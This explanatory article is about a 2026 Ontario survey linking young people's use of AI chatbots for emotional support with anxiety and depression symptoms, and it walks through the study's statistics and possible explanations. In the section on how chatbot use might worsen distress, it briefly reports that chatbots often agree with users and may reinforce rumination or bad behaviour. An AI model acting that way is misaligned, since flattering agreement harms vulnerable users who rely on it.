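# Young people's use of AI chatbots for emotional support and its link to emotional problems

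## What the study reported and the terms needed to read it

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Chatbots became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and children and teenagers now use them for schoolwork, looking things up and fun. Some also talk to them about worries, loneliness, quarrels with friends or trouble at home. Psychologists and paediatricians want to know whether these young people are in worse emotional health than those who don't use chatbots this way and, if so, whether chatbot use contributes to it.

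The medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics* published *Affective Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Youth Mental Health*, by Kamilla Bonnesen, Amanda Krygsman, Sarah Hobson, Daphne Korczak and Tracy Vaillancourt, online on 31 August 2026. The study used anonymous school surveys of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) in Ontario, Canada. About one in five students reported having gone to an AI chatbot for emotional support or for advice on getting along with friends, family or other people. Of those students, 57.7% had emotional problems above a clinical threshold, compared with 29.2% of the others, according to *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, an announcement from the University of Ottawa, where Bonnesen and Vaillancourt work. *Emotional problems* here are symptoms of anxiety and depression as scored by a questionnaire, not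 diagnosed by a clinician, and the *clinical threshold* is the score above which those symptoms count as clinically significant. Bonnesen said, "This doesn't mean that AI is causing these struggles." She reads such use as a possible sign that a young person needs more human connection and support.

### Kinds of chatbot

Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Because nobody writes their replies in advance, the same chatbot can explain photosynthesis and respond to a message about a break-up, even if its maker didn't have break-ups in mind.

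ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are *general-purpose chatbots*, which converse on any subject and were not built as a mental health service. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes them as tools for work, education and entertainment whose conversational style and first-person language sometimes lead people to treat them as persons. A *companion chatbot* is designed to act as a friend, partner or character. A well-known example is Character.AI, where users chat with invented or famous personalities.

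The line between the two is not always clear. The State of California's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), which requires safeguards for companion chatbots, defines one as a system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-activated speakers that form no continuing relationship. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its maker markets it, so on a plain reading it could include ChatGPT.

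The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) instead lists Character.AI with ChatGPT as general-purpose. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a response from an American charity for young people's mental health, also counts companion AI as general-purpose. Sorting programs by what their makers built them to do is simpler and separates two products that may affect people differently.

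Survey researchers often don't separate them, however. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, lists ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai together as examples of chatbots. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, uses a broader definition of AI that includes search-engine summaries, image generators and writing aids, so a child who has never opened a chatbot can count as a daily "AI user".

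Developers also build wellness apps for stress or low mood. These apps make no medical claims, so regulators do not treat them as medical devices. Woebot is one of the American Psychological Association's examples. Most of the encouraging evidence comes from these apps. The association noted in November 2025 that the studies suggesting lower stress, loneliness or depression did not include general-purpose chatbots. A good result for a wellness app is therefore weak evidence about a teenager confiding in ChatGPT.

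### Affective and functional use

Bonnesen and colleagues separated *affective* use, which means seeking emotional support or advice about feelings or relationships from a chatbot, from *functional* use, which means schoolwork and similar tasks. Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) begin *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* with a teenage girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a problem with a friend. If she told a chatbot that her best friend had left her out of a group chat and asked whether to bring it up, that would be affective use, while asking the same chatbot why a sign changes in an algebra problem would be functional use.

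The affective category is broad. Under the University of Ottawa's wording, a student who once asked a chatbot how to phrase an apology and a student who confides in one every night would both count as affective users. The American Psychological Association counts asking for another perspective, or for ways to improve one's mood, as emotional support. *When Kids Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, an article by The White Hatter, a Canadian group that gives talks on technology to parents and students, gives a bleaker example: "Nobody at school likes me and I don't know what to do."

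Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness or dependence. They found that most of the users they sampled kept to neutral or practical matters, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The classifiers measure affective use from what people type, whereas a survey relies on what people remember and are willing to report.

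The terms "affective" and "functional" describe uses of AI, and the same person often uses it in both ways. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China, about two-thirds of them aged 18 to 34, on how much emotional support, companionship, information and practical help they got from AI. The researchers then used a clustering method to sort respondents with similar answers into five groups. The largest group, 378 people, scored highest on emotional support and companionship and was also above average on information and practical help. A group of 154 scored low on everything. The researchers reported that the number of groups was unstable, so the exact split deserves little weight, but the overlap fits the Ontario team's finding that affective use was more common among students who relied heavily on AI for their schoolwork.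 Comparing affective users with everyone else therefore partly means comparing heavy AI users with light ones, unless researchers take functional use into account, as Bonnesen and colleagues did.

### What "twice as likely" means

*Prevalence* is the share of a group that has a condition at the time of measurement. A *prevalence ratio* is one group's share divided by another's: if 30 in 100 smokers have a chronic cough and 10 in 100 non-smokers do, the ratio is 3. For the Ontario students the sum is

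57.7% ÷ 29.2% ≈ 1.98

and Medical Dialogues, a news site for health professionals, gives the same figure. Hence "twice as likely".

A prevalence ratio of 2 can come from 58% against 29% or from 2% against 1%, so it means little without the percentages behind it. It also differs from an odds ratio, another common measure in health research, which compares the number of people with a condition to the number without it in each group. The Ontario percentages would yield an odds ratio of about 3.3, and the difference between that figure and a prevalence ratio of 2 from another study would come entirely from the arithmetic. Prevalence counts the people who have a condition now, so a prevalence ratio of 2 means that one group is twice as likely to have emotional problems, not that it is twice as likely to develop them.

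Two things can also go together when neither causes the other. Primary-school children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more years of reading. Age is a *confounder* here, a factor that influences both things and so creates a link between them. In a study of chatbot use, a confounder would be anything that makes a young person both more distressed and more inclined to confide in a chatbot.

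The usual remedy is *adjustment*, a statistical comparison of people who are alike on other measured factors. Among children who are all exactly eight, for example, the link between foot size and reading scores almost disappears. In the Ontario study the link shrank, but clinical-level emotional problems were still 26% more prevalent among affective users after the researchers adjusted for demographic factors, loneliness, functional AI use and *mattering* (feeling important to and valued by other people).

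Adjustment works only for factors that researchers measured well. It can also remove part of the effect they want to study. Salt, for example, does some of its damage by raising blood pressure, so a researcher who adjusts for blood pressure when studying salt and strokes will miss part of the harm.

*Reverse causation* is when the supposed effect brings about the supposed cause. The White Hatter gives the example that people in hospital waiting rooms are sicker than people in coffee shops, but waiting rooms don't make people ill. Similarly, distress may lead students to use chatbots.

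### Which study for which question

To find out how common affective use is, researchers can survey a sample of young people once. A study that measures everything at one time is *cross-sectional*. For example, a health department could run a cross-sectional study by asking 2,000 adults on a single day about their coffee drinking and sleep. When estimating how common something is, who is in the sample matters more than how many people are in it. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teenagers, recruited through their parents from a standing panel. The sample was meant to represent all Americans aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The Ontario team had 27 times as many students, but they came from four school boards. Its figure of one in five is therefore reliable for those boards, but less so for Ontario as a whole and even less so for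 Canada.

A one-off survey that asks about both affective use and distress can show whether the two go together, but not which came first. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that the more frequent AI users were also lonelier. It wrote that a single survey cannot determine whether AI use leads to loneliness, lonely children use more AI, or some other factor contributes to both. The Ontario study has the same limit. Its data collection ran from May 2025 to March 2026 because it took that long to cover the schools, and the analysis does not track how individual students changed.

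To learn which comes first, researchers need a *longitudinal* study, which measures the same people two or more times. If they record children's sleep and weight at age eight and again at ten, they can check whether the short sleepers at eight went on to gain more weight. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show whether AI use is rising but not whether any particular child grew lonelier after starting to use AI. In an interview with Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), a researcher called for longitudinal work to settle whether vulnerable young people seek out AI tools or AI use contributes to later difficulties. Even knowing the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a confounder can come before both. A family break-up at seven, for example, could shorten a child's sleep and also change what the child eats.

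Testing how chatbot use affects people calls for a *randomised experiment*, which assigns people to conditions by chance. In a drug trial, a coin toss might decide who gets a painkiller and who gets a dummy pill. Chance tends to spread confounders evenly between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the painkiller.

Random assignment supports conclusions about cause only for what was assigned. Phang and colleagues followed 981 people for 28 days and randomly assigned which version of ChatGPT they used and what instructions they got, so a difference between versions is good evidence about the versions. But participants partly chose how much time they spent with the program, so a link between long use and poor well-being is open to the same doubts as a link in a survey. Researchers also cannot ethically make teenagers depressed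 to see whether they open a chatbot, so evidence that distress leads to use has to come mainly from following people over time.

Two other kinds of evidence are relevant to harm. Researchers can pose as a distressed teenager to see how a chatbot replies, but they can't learn from this what a real teenager would do next. A well-documented individual case can establish that a certain kind of harm occurs, though not how often.

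## The Ontario survey of 39,761 students

### How students took part

Bonnesen and colleagues took their data from the Ontario Health and Peer Relations Study, a school survey that Vaillancourt's team runs with School Mental Health Ontario, a provincial body that helps school boards with mental health. Most of the questions are about bullying, safety, friendships, health and habits such as screen time, and some are included to meet the data requirements of Ontario's Ministry of Education. The team didn't design the survey to study AI. The Toronto District School Board used it as its 2025 school climate survey. Boards could adapt the university's draft to their needs.

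That freedom may explain why the AI study is so much smaller than the survey it came from, since presumably only some boards asked about AI. Hobson, Krygsman and colleagues (2026), in *Bullying Victimization and Mattering*, used the same survey to study bullying and counted 161,574 students with usable answers in spring 2025 alone. The AI study has about a quarter of that number, from four boards. Neither the University of Ottawa's statement nor Medical Dialogues' summary of the journal abstract names the boards or gives the share of their students who took part, so it is hard to tell whom the survey missed. Students who are often absent, for instance, are more likely to miss a classroom survey, and they may be more distressed than other students.

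Hobson and colleagues report that students could take part if they agreed and their parents did not object. Letting parents opt out usually brings in more families than asking them to sign a consent form. The Hamilton-Wentworth District School Board (HWDSB) described the procedure for the same survey in its *Parent/Guardian Information Letter* (2025). Teachers read out the instructions, students could skip any question, and the youngest needed about 25 minutes. Students who opted out got a pretend survey, with questions such as how much they liked pizza, so that classmates wouldn't notice. Hamilton may not be one of the four boards in the AI study, but the letter comes from the same research team.

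Students did not give their names, but a classmate at the next desk could have seen their answers, a risk that HWDSB (2026) acknowledged in a later letter. If some students therefore hid both their distress and their chatbot use, the link between the two would look weaker than it is.

Joke answers would instead exaggerate the link, because a student who picks the most extreme answer to every question appears both very distressed and very keen on chatbots. Hobson and colleagues removed about 5% of students because they had admitted to answering dishonestly, failed at least three attention checks or written mischievous replies. The AI study comes from the same group, which probably screened its answers in the same way. Even if 400 students who answered as a joke remained, and all of them counted as distressed chatbot users, removing them would lower the ratio only from 1.98 to about 1.90, so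 joke answers alone are unlikely to explain the result.

The team also gives each student an anonymous code so it can link their answers from year to year. HWDSB told parents that the team planned further rounds in 2027 and 2028. If boards keep the AI questions, the project could eventually track how individual students' answers to them change.

### The questions about AI, loneliness and mattering

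The University of Ottawa and the Danish newspaper report *Hver femte unge bruger AI til at håndtere følelsesmæssige problemer* (B.T., 2026) paraphrase the question about affective use in nearly the same way, but neither gives its exact wording. It is therefore unclear whether students answered about their whole lives or only recent months, and which programs they had in mind.

The published comparison has only two groups, affective users and everyone else, so it can't show whether students who confide in a chatbot daily differ from those who did so during a single bad week. The researchers must have recorded the amount of functional use, because they report how emotional problems varied with it. Medimap, a Canadian health-care booking company, says 43.2% of students used AI for schoolwork, but that figure deserves little weight because it appears in neither the university's statement nor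 Medical Dialogues' summary.

Hobson and colleagues measured mattering with six questions, including "How important are you to others?" and one about how much others would miss the student. Students chose from four options for each question, ranging from "not at all" to "a lot", and the researchers averaged their answers. The AI study probably used the same questions, since it drew on the same survey. Neither the university nor Medical Dialogues identifies the loneliness questionnaire.

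Some students skipped questions. Dropping all of them would shrink the sample and could skew it, so the researchers used statistical models that allow for missing answers. In the bullying paper, the team left out students without scores on its main measures and used such a model only for missing data on grade and ethnicity. Neither the university nor Medical Dialogues explains which missing answers the models covered in the AI study. Such models work well if the recorded answers predict the missing ones. If very unhappy students skipped the questions about sadness, and their other answers didn't reveal their unhappiness, the results would still undercount them.

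The models also accounted for the grouping of students within schools. Students at the same school share teachers, a neighbourhood and perhaps a liking for a particular app, so 500 students from one school provide less information than 500 from across the province. Ignoring this would make the results look more precise than they are.

### The checklist of emotional problems

The emotional problems score comes from the Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales, a symptom checklist that researchers, mostly at McMaster University, built for a 2014 survey of Ontario families. They wanted a checklist that was shorter than the established one, which has over 100 items, but broader than a popular short one.

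Duncan, Georgiades and colleagues, in *The 2014 Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales (OCHS-EBS) Part I*, describe how they did it. They started with 72 statements and asked 19 specialists, mostly child psychologists and psychiatrists, how closely each one matched a symptom in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. A statement qualified if at least 14 of the 19 called the match good or excellent, and the team added four others that the specialists had ranked highly. After dropping seven that fitted their scale poorly or overlapped too much with others, the team had 52 items covering seven disorders. Three of these concern behaviour and attention. The other four concern anxiety and depression:

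| Scale | Items | One of the items | Highest possible score | Average, boys 12–17 | Average, girls 12–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 6 | Finds it hard to stop worrying | 12 | 2.67 | 3.90 |
| Depression | 9 | Has trouble enjoying self | 18 | 2.30 | 3.46 |
| Social anxiety | 5 | Gets anxious about meeting new people | 10 | 2.75 | 3.44 |
| Separation anxiety | 7 | Worries that bad things will happen to loved ones | 14 | 1.64 | 2.29 |

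Young people rate how well each item has described them over the past six months as never or not true (0), sometimes or somewhat true (1), or often or very true (2). A girl who answers "often" to three of the generalised anxiety items, "sometimes" to two and "never" to one scores 8 out of 12, about twice the average for girls her age in 2014.

Researchers sometimes combine different scales into "emotional problems". *Identifying patterns of substance use and mental health concerns among adolescents*, a study of teenagers in an outpatient programme, uses generalised anxiety, social anxiety and depression. *Adolescent health outcomes*, a study of maltreatment and bullying, adds separation anxiety. The whole checklist also comes in a 25-item version, which would suit a survey that covers so much in 25 minutes. Neither the university nor Medical Dialogues specifies which scales or version Bonnesen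 and colleagues used.

The choice somewhat affects how stable the scores are. When 96 young people filled in the checklist again one to two weeks later, their scores correlated at 0.78 for generalised anxiety, social anxiety and depression (1 would be a perfect correlation), but only at 0.54 for separation anxiety.

The students' ages are a bigger concern. Duncan and colleagues tested the self-report version on 12- to 17-year-olds and relied on parents' reports for younger children. The Ontario students were about 13 on average, according to The White Hatter, and the youngest were about 9, so many of them answered a self-report questionnaire that its developers had tested only on older children. A nine-year-old may understand "anxious or on edge" differently from a teenager.

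### Where the clinical threshold lies

The checklist produces a score, and researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as a problem. Medical Dialogues describes the AI study's threshold as validated, but neither it nor the university states the threshold or explains how the researchers chose it.

*Adolescent health outcomes* set its cut-offs using worldwide estimates of how many young people have an anxiety disorder (6.5%) or major depression (2.6%). If the cut-offs matched those estimates exactly, at most about 9% of the students would have scored above either one. In the AI study, about 35% of students were above the threshold, so Bonnesen and colleagues can't have matched their sample to the worldwide figures. They may have used a lower cut-off, or one from an earlier sample with fewer distressed students.

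The checklist's developers compared its yes-or-no results with those of the MINI-KID, a standard interview with fixed questions about symptoms. In *Comparing the reliability and validity of youth‐reported checklists and standardized interviews*, Duncan, Wang and Boyle studied 325 people aged 12 to 18 who answered for themselves. The average kappa between the brief checklist and interviews was 0.586, on a scale where 0 means two methods agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

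If the checklist and the interview each flagged 20 out of 100 teenagers, a kappa of 0.586 would mean that about 13 teenagers were flagged by both. That is decent agreement for comparing groups, but too low for diagnosing an individual child.

The interview is imperfect too. In the 2014 survey, the interviewers were not clinicians and were told to read the questions as written, without probing. When the same teenagers repeated both, the interview was about as consistent as the checklist (kappas of 0.670 and 0.695). After correcting for inconsistency in both methods, Duncan, Wang and Boyle put the agreement between them at 0.841. This suggests that the two measure much the same thing, though the uncorrected agreement is a better guide to how often their actual results differ.

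Parents' answers gave a similar picture. *The 25-Item Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales-Brief Version* (Boyle, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) found a kappa of 0.721 between checklist and interview for emotional disorder. *The 2014 Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales (OCHS-EBS) Part II* (Boyle, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) examined parents' reports on the full checklist and found that, when repeated, it classified specific disorders nearly as consistently as the interview did. But parents report less distress than teenagers do. In the 2014 survey, parents of 12- to 17-year-olds gave their children an average generalised anxiety score of 1.89, while the young people gave themselves 3.26. The share in the AI study may be high partly because it asked the students rather than their parents.

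The 35% figure is unremarkable for a questionnaire that students fill in themselves. The closest provincial figure, which uses a different measure, comes from a province-wide student survey cited in a press release from CAMH, the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto. In that survey, 38% rated their own mental health as fair or poor. The Peak's *survey of 15000 teenagers reveals half are experiencing mental health struggles* (2024) reports on another Canadian survey, outside Ontario, in which nearly 40% screened positive for depression or anxiety. If the worldwide estimates are roughly right for Ontario, 35% is several times too high to be the share of students with a disorder.

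### Twice as likely, and 26% more likely

The university reports 8,408 affective users, 21.1% of the sample, which leaves 31,353 other students. Applying the two percentages to these groups gives the approximate number above the threshold in each:

0.577 × 8,408 ≈ 4,850

0.292 × 31,353 ≈ 9,160

(4,850 + 9,160) ÷ 39,761 ≈ 35%

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | All |
|---|---|---|---|
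| Affective users | 4,850 (57.7%) | 3,560 (42.3%) | 8,408 |
| Other students | 9,160 (29.2%) | 22,200 (70.8%) | 31,353 |
| All students | 14,010 (35.2%) | 25,750 (64.8%) | 39,761 |

The cells are rounded to the nearest ten, so they don't add up exactly.

About 35% of the roughly 14,010 students above the distress threshold had turned to a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 14% of those below it. A school that tried to identify distressed students by asking whether they had used a chatbot this way would miss about two in three of them, and about four in ten of those it identified would be below the threshold.

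For the prevalence ratio of 1.98, Medical Dialogues gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.91 to 2.04. If the survey were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. An interval calculated from the table alone, treating students as independent of one another, is about 1.93 to 2.03. The published interval is only a little wider, so the grouping of students within schools seems to have reduced precision only slightly. The interval accounts only for chance variation, and a vague question or an unusual set of school boards could cause a larger error.

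The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width. The affective users' average would have to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher to produce 57.7% and 29.2% (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically spread around their average). If the cut-off were strict enough that only 10% of the other students exceeded it, about 29% of affective users would exceed it, and the ratio would be nearly 3. If half of the other students exceeded it, the ratio would be about 1.5. Real checklist scores don't follow an exact bell curve, but the ratio still depends on the cut-off, so "twice as likely" describes these students at this cut-off and may not hold at another.

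After adjustment, emotional problems were still 26% more prevalent among affective users. In a group where 29.2% of non-users had emotional problems, about 37% of comparable affective users would have them. That is a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 28.5 before adjustment, so most of the raw difference is associated with the other factors the researchers measured. The university gives only the final figure, without a confidence interval or intermediate results, so it is unclear whether loneliness accounts for most of the reduction or whether other factors, such as age and gender, do.

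Some of the shrinkage may come from overlap between the questionnaires. One item on the full depression scale is "Feels worthless or inferior", and a student who agrees with it will probably also report mattering little to others. Adjusting for mattering therefore removes some of the distress the study was meant to compare. This is one reason the 26% is not an estimate of chatbots' effect on students.

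Functional use had a weaker link with emotional problems. Medical Dialogues describes a moderate dose-response relationship, meaning that emotional problems became more common as use increased, and The White Hatter calls the link modest. Neither gives numbers, so it is unclear how steeply the problems rose with use. Students who rely on AI for most of their schoolwork may be struggling at school, which is distressing in itself.

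### Differences between groups

Affective use was more common among girls and gender-diverse students than among boys, and among Black, Indigenous and other racialised students than among white students. It also rose with age, though only slightly, according to Medical Dialogues. Neither that summary nor the university's statement breaks down the 21.1% by group, so the share among girls in grade 11, for example, could be well above it.

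Gender probably explains part of the raw link. Girls scored higher than boys on every anxiety and depression scale in 2014, and girls in the AI study were more likely to be affective users. Affective users would therefore have higher average scores even if chatbot use and distress were otherwise unrelated. The adjustment for demographic factors accounts for this gender difference.

The researchers also tested for *interactions*, meaning whether the link between affective use and emotional problems was stronger in some groups than in others. A group can use chatbots for support more often without having a stronger link, and at least one news report seems to have confused the two. 林 (2026), in *把AI當「心事顧問」？*, a Taiwanese article that drew on American newspapers, reported a stronger link among girls, gender-diverse students and racialised students. Medical Dialogues, which follows the abstract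 closely, reports a weaker link among gender-diverse students than among boys. Medical Dialogues is more likely to be right, because the groups listed in the Taiwanese article are the ones in which affective use was more common.

The link could be weaker among gender-diverse students because many non-users were already above the threshold, not because chatbots matter less to them. If 60% of gender-diverse non-users were above it, a ratio of 1.98 would put 119% of users there, which is impossible. Even the full gap of 28.5 percentage points would yield a ratio of only about 1.5. Neither account gives the actual percentage for non-users, but Hobson and colleagues found that gender-diverse students felt they mattered less than other students did, which fits a high level of distress.

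Gender-diverse students are also a small group, making up 3.5% of students in grades 7 to 12 in the bullying paper. Younger children weren't asked the question. The same share of the AI sample would be at most about 1,400 students.

Medical Dialogues reports that the association did not differ significantly by school level, presumably meaning elementary versus secondary. A big difference would probably have shown up in a sample this large. The elementary result is less reliable, though, because many of those children were under 12, the youngest age at which Duncan and colleagues had tested the self-report checklist.

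## What could explain the link

Distress may lead young people to chatbots, or chatbot use may worsen distress. Something else, such as bullying, may cause both. Or the questionnaire may make the link look stronger than it is. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different results in other kinds of study:

| Explanation | If researchers follow students over time | If chance decides who uses a chatbot |
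|---|---|---|
| Distress leads to chatbot use | Distressed students are more likely to start confiding in chatbots later | Users and non-users end up equally distressed |
| Chatbot use worsens distress | Distress rises more among users than among similar non-users | Users end up more distressed |
| Something else drives both | Use and distress both rise after, say, bullying begins | Users and non-users end up equally distressed |
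| Measurement inflates the link | The link shrinks when usage logs or clinical interviews replace students' own reports | Users and non-users end up equally distressed |

A one-off survey can't distinguish between the four explanations, because all of them would produce more distress among affective users. Most research on people's relationships with chatbots has this problem. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications, 22 of which reported original findings on how people rely on chatbots or grow attached to them. Heavier or more dependent use often went with loneliness and depressive symptoms, but Yan judged that none of the 22 supported a firm causal model.

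### Distress leads to chatbot use

Distressed teenagers have more reason than others to look for support, and a chatbot offers more privacy than a parent or school counsellor. Consuelo Cagande, an American child psychiatrist whom 林 cites, suggests that some young people fear criticism if they tell a person about their problems. In a 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 by the research institute RAND, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, according to the abstract in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). They may have wanted privacy, but some may have had nobody to tell.

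A chatbot is also always available. Moore and colleagues describe a girl lying awake at 2 a.m. She can't easily ring a friend at that hour, but a chatbot will answer her within seconds.

Reverse causation could produce the whole raw result. Take 1,000 students, 352 of them distressed, which is the Ontario proportion, and assume that chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood. If 35% of the distressed students and 14% of the others turn to a chatbot for support, there will be about 123 distressed users and 91 other users:

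Distressed share of users: 123 ÷ 214 ≈ 57.5%

Distressed share of non-users: 229 ÷ 786 ≈ 29.1%

These are almost exactly the published figures of 57.7% and 29.2%. Distressed students only need to be about 2.5 times as likely as others to try a chatbot, which seems a small difference for something people use when they feel bad. People with headaches are presumably far more than 2.5 times as likely as others to take a painkiller.

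The RAND survey allows a rough comparison. In *More youths report using AI chatbots* (2026), having spoken to a physician about mental health in the previous six months was associated with chatbot use (odds ratio 1.89, confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). About 19% of the sample had used chatbots for mental health advice, so the equivalent prevalence ratio is around 1.6. This is well below 2.5, but the confidence interval is wide and speaking to a physician is a poor measure of distress.

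*Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian article about the Ontario study, reports that the researchers suppose struggling children turn to chatbots. The University of Ottawa's own statement leaves open whether emotional problems lead to chatbot use or result from it.

### Chatbot use worsens distress

One proposed mechanism is *displacement*, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, listed it among the potential risks in an interview with Contemporary Pediatrics. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) logged activity on children's phones and tablets and found that most spent only two or three minutes a day in AI apps, which suggests that displacement can't apply to most young users. A few spent hours on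 the apps at weekends, and displacement is a more serious possibility for those children. Even a short chat could do harm if it replaced one important conversation with a parent.

*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that adolescents in England seem to use chatbots in addition to conventional sources of help. This is evidence against chatbots replacing professional help, though these adolescents could still be seeing less of their friends.

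Another proposed explanation is that chatbots often agree with users. Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* that this may reinforce bad behaviour. A likely example is *rumination*, repeatedly going over a worry without resolving it. If a girl suspects that her friends dislike her, a sister might disagree or get bored and change the subject. A chatbot that accepts the suspicion and invites her to say more could keep her dwelling on it for an hour.

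How much harm would chatbots have to do to produce the raw gap on their own? Without chatbots, 29.2% of the affective users would have been above the threshold anyway, like the other students. Chatbots would then have had to push about four in ten of the remaining affective users over it:

(57.7 − 29.2) ÷ (100 − 29.2) ≈ 40%

That is hard to believe, because even a student who once asked a chatbot how to word an apology counts as an affective user. To explain the adjusted gap of about 8 percentage points, chatbots would have to push about one in nine over the threshold. That is still a lot, but it is easier to believe, especially if the harm fell mostly on heavy users.

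Distress could also lead young people to use chatbots, and that use could in turn worsen their distress. A lonely boy might confide in a chatbot, see less of his one friend, grow lonelier and confide in it more. In such a loop, two fairly weak effects could add up to a strong link.

The two effects could also work in opposite directions, so chatbots could still help despite the link. Suppose they had brought one in ten distressed users in Ontario back below the threshold. Then about 5,390 users would have been distressed at first, rather than the 4,850 in the survey. The survey would show the same table if distressed students were about three times as likely as others to try a chatbot, rather than 2.5 times.

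### Something else drives both

Being bullied is distressing, and a bullied student may have no friend to confide in. Neither the university nor Medical Dialogues lists bullying among the factors the researchers adjusted for, but the adjustments for loneliness and mattering probably capture some of its influence.

Family conflict could work in the same way, since a student who is fighting with her parents can't easily ask them for advice. The definition of affective use also includes asking a chatbot for advice on getting along with family. Students with a family problem are more likely to need such advice, and the problem may be causing their distress.

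Poor access to care could leave distress untreated and make a free chatbot more attractive. McBain, Stein and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that 18% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode within a year and that 40% of those received no mental health care. In the RAND survey, Black respondents had about five times the odds of white respondents of using chatbots for mental health support at least monthly, though the very wide confidence interval (1.44 to 20.66) makes the size of that difference uncertain. The researchers speculated that Black youth may find professionals less responsive to their needs. Sandle reports that chatbot use in England was also markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. But RAND respondents who had spoken to a physician used chatbots more than those who had not, which counts against the idea that lack of access is the main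 reason for use.

Students who spend a lot of time online have more opportunities to try a chatbot and may also sleep less. Nagata and colleagues cite earlier research linking screen time and social media with mental health symptoms. In the Ontario data, emotional problems were more common among students who used AI more for schoolwork, although getting help with algebra has no obvious way of making a student anxious. Something else about heavy AI users probably explains at least part of that pattern, and it may also contribute to the link with affective use.

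### Measurement inflates the link

The Ontario students reported their feelings and their chatbot use in the same sitting. Students who felt low that day may have more easily remembered feeling bad and seeking help, which would strengthen the link. Students also differ in how much they are willing to admit, and those who admit to more emotional problems may also admit to more chatbot use.

Suppose that distress and chatbot use are unrelated, but some students are less candid about both. Of 1,000 students, 48% are distressed and 28% have used a chatbot for support. Half the students answer honestly. Among the rest, only half of those who are distressed report it, and only half of those who have used a chatbot report that. Of the students who reported using a chatbot, 40% would then also report distress, compared with 35% of the others, a ratio of about 1.15. That is far below 1.98, even though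 the assumed difference in candour is large. It could account for more than half of the 26% excess that remained after adjustment, but adjusting for loneliness would remove some of the distortion, because reserved students presumably play down their loneliness too.

Other errors make the link look weaker than it is. If students forget that they have used a chatbot for support, and distressed students forget as often as the rest, some users are counted as non-users and the two groups look more alike. Usage logs would solve the memory problem, but a log of time spent in an app doesn't show whether a student was discussing a break-up or a chemistry assignment.

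Measurement is a bigger problem in studies of chatbot "dependence". Yan found that questionnaires with similar names measure different things, including emotional closeness, handing over mental work, and loss of control. Some items are about discomfort when the chatbot is unavailable, or about using it to change one's mood. People who are anxious or depressed for other reasons may score higher on such items, so a study comparing dependence with distress may partly measure distress twice. The Ontario question largely avoids this because, as the university describes it, the question covered only whether students had turned to a chatbot.

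### Why the ratio falls from 1.98 to 1.26

An invented example with loneliness as the only measured factor shows how adjustment can shrink a ratio:

| | Share who are lonely | Above the threshold, if lonely | Above the threshold, if not lonely | Above the threshold, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective users | 73% | 70% | 25% | 58% |
| Other students | 26% | 56% | 20% | 29% |

Overall, affective users are about twice as likely to be above the threshold. The ratio is only 1.25 both among lonely students (70 ÷ 56) and among the rest (25 ÷ 20). Most of the raw gap is because affective users are more likely to be lonely.

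How to interpret this depends on why they are lonely. If loneliness came first and led to both distress and chatbot use, it is a confounder, and adjusting for it has removed a misleading part of the gap. If confiding in a chatbot made them lonelier, and that loneliness caused distress, it is a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to effect, and adjusting for it has hidden some of the harm. The same applies to mattering. A student might turn to a chatbot because she feels unimportant to people, or she might feel unimportant because she has stopped talking to them.

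The data can't settle which reading is right. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) explains that confounding and mediation are statistically identical and that researchers can tell them apart only on conceptual grounds. Similarly, Cintron and Thoemmes note in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* that several causal diagrams with the same three variables can fit the data equally well, which makes it harder to claim that one variable is the step between the other two.

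Social media researchers face the same choice. *Roles of Psychosocial Factors on the Association Between Online Social Networking Use*, a study of 4,237 adolescents, treated increased conflict with mothers as a step on the path from social networking to depressive symptoms, and attributed about 5% of the link to it. A researcher who thinks quarrels drive teenagers online could instead treat the conflict as a confounder.

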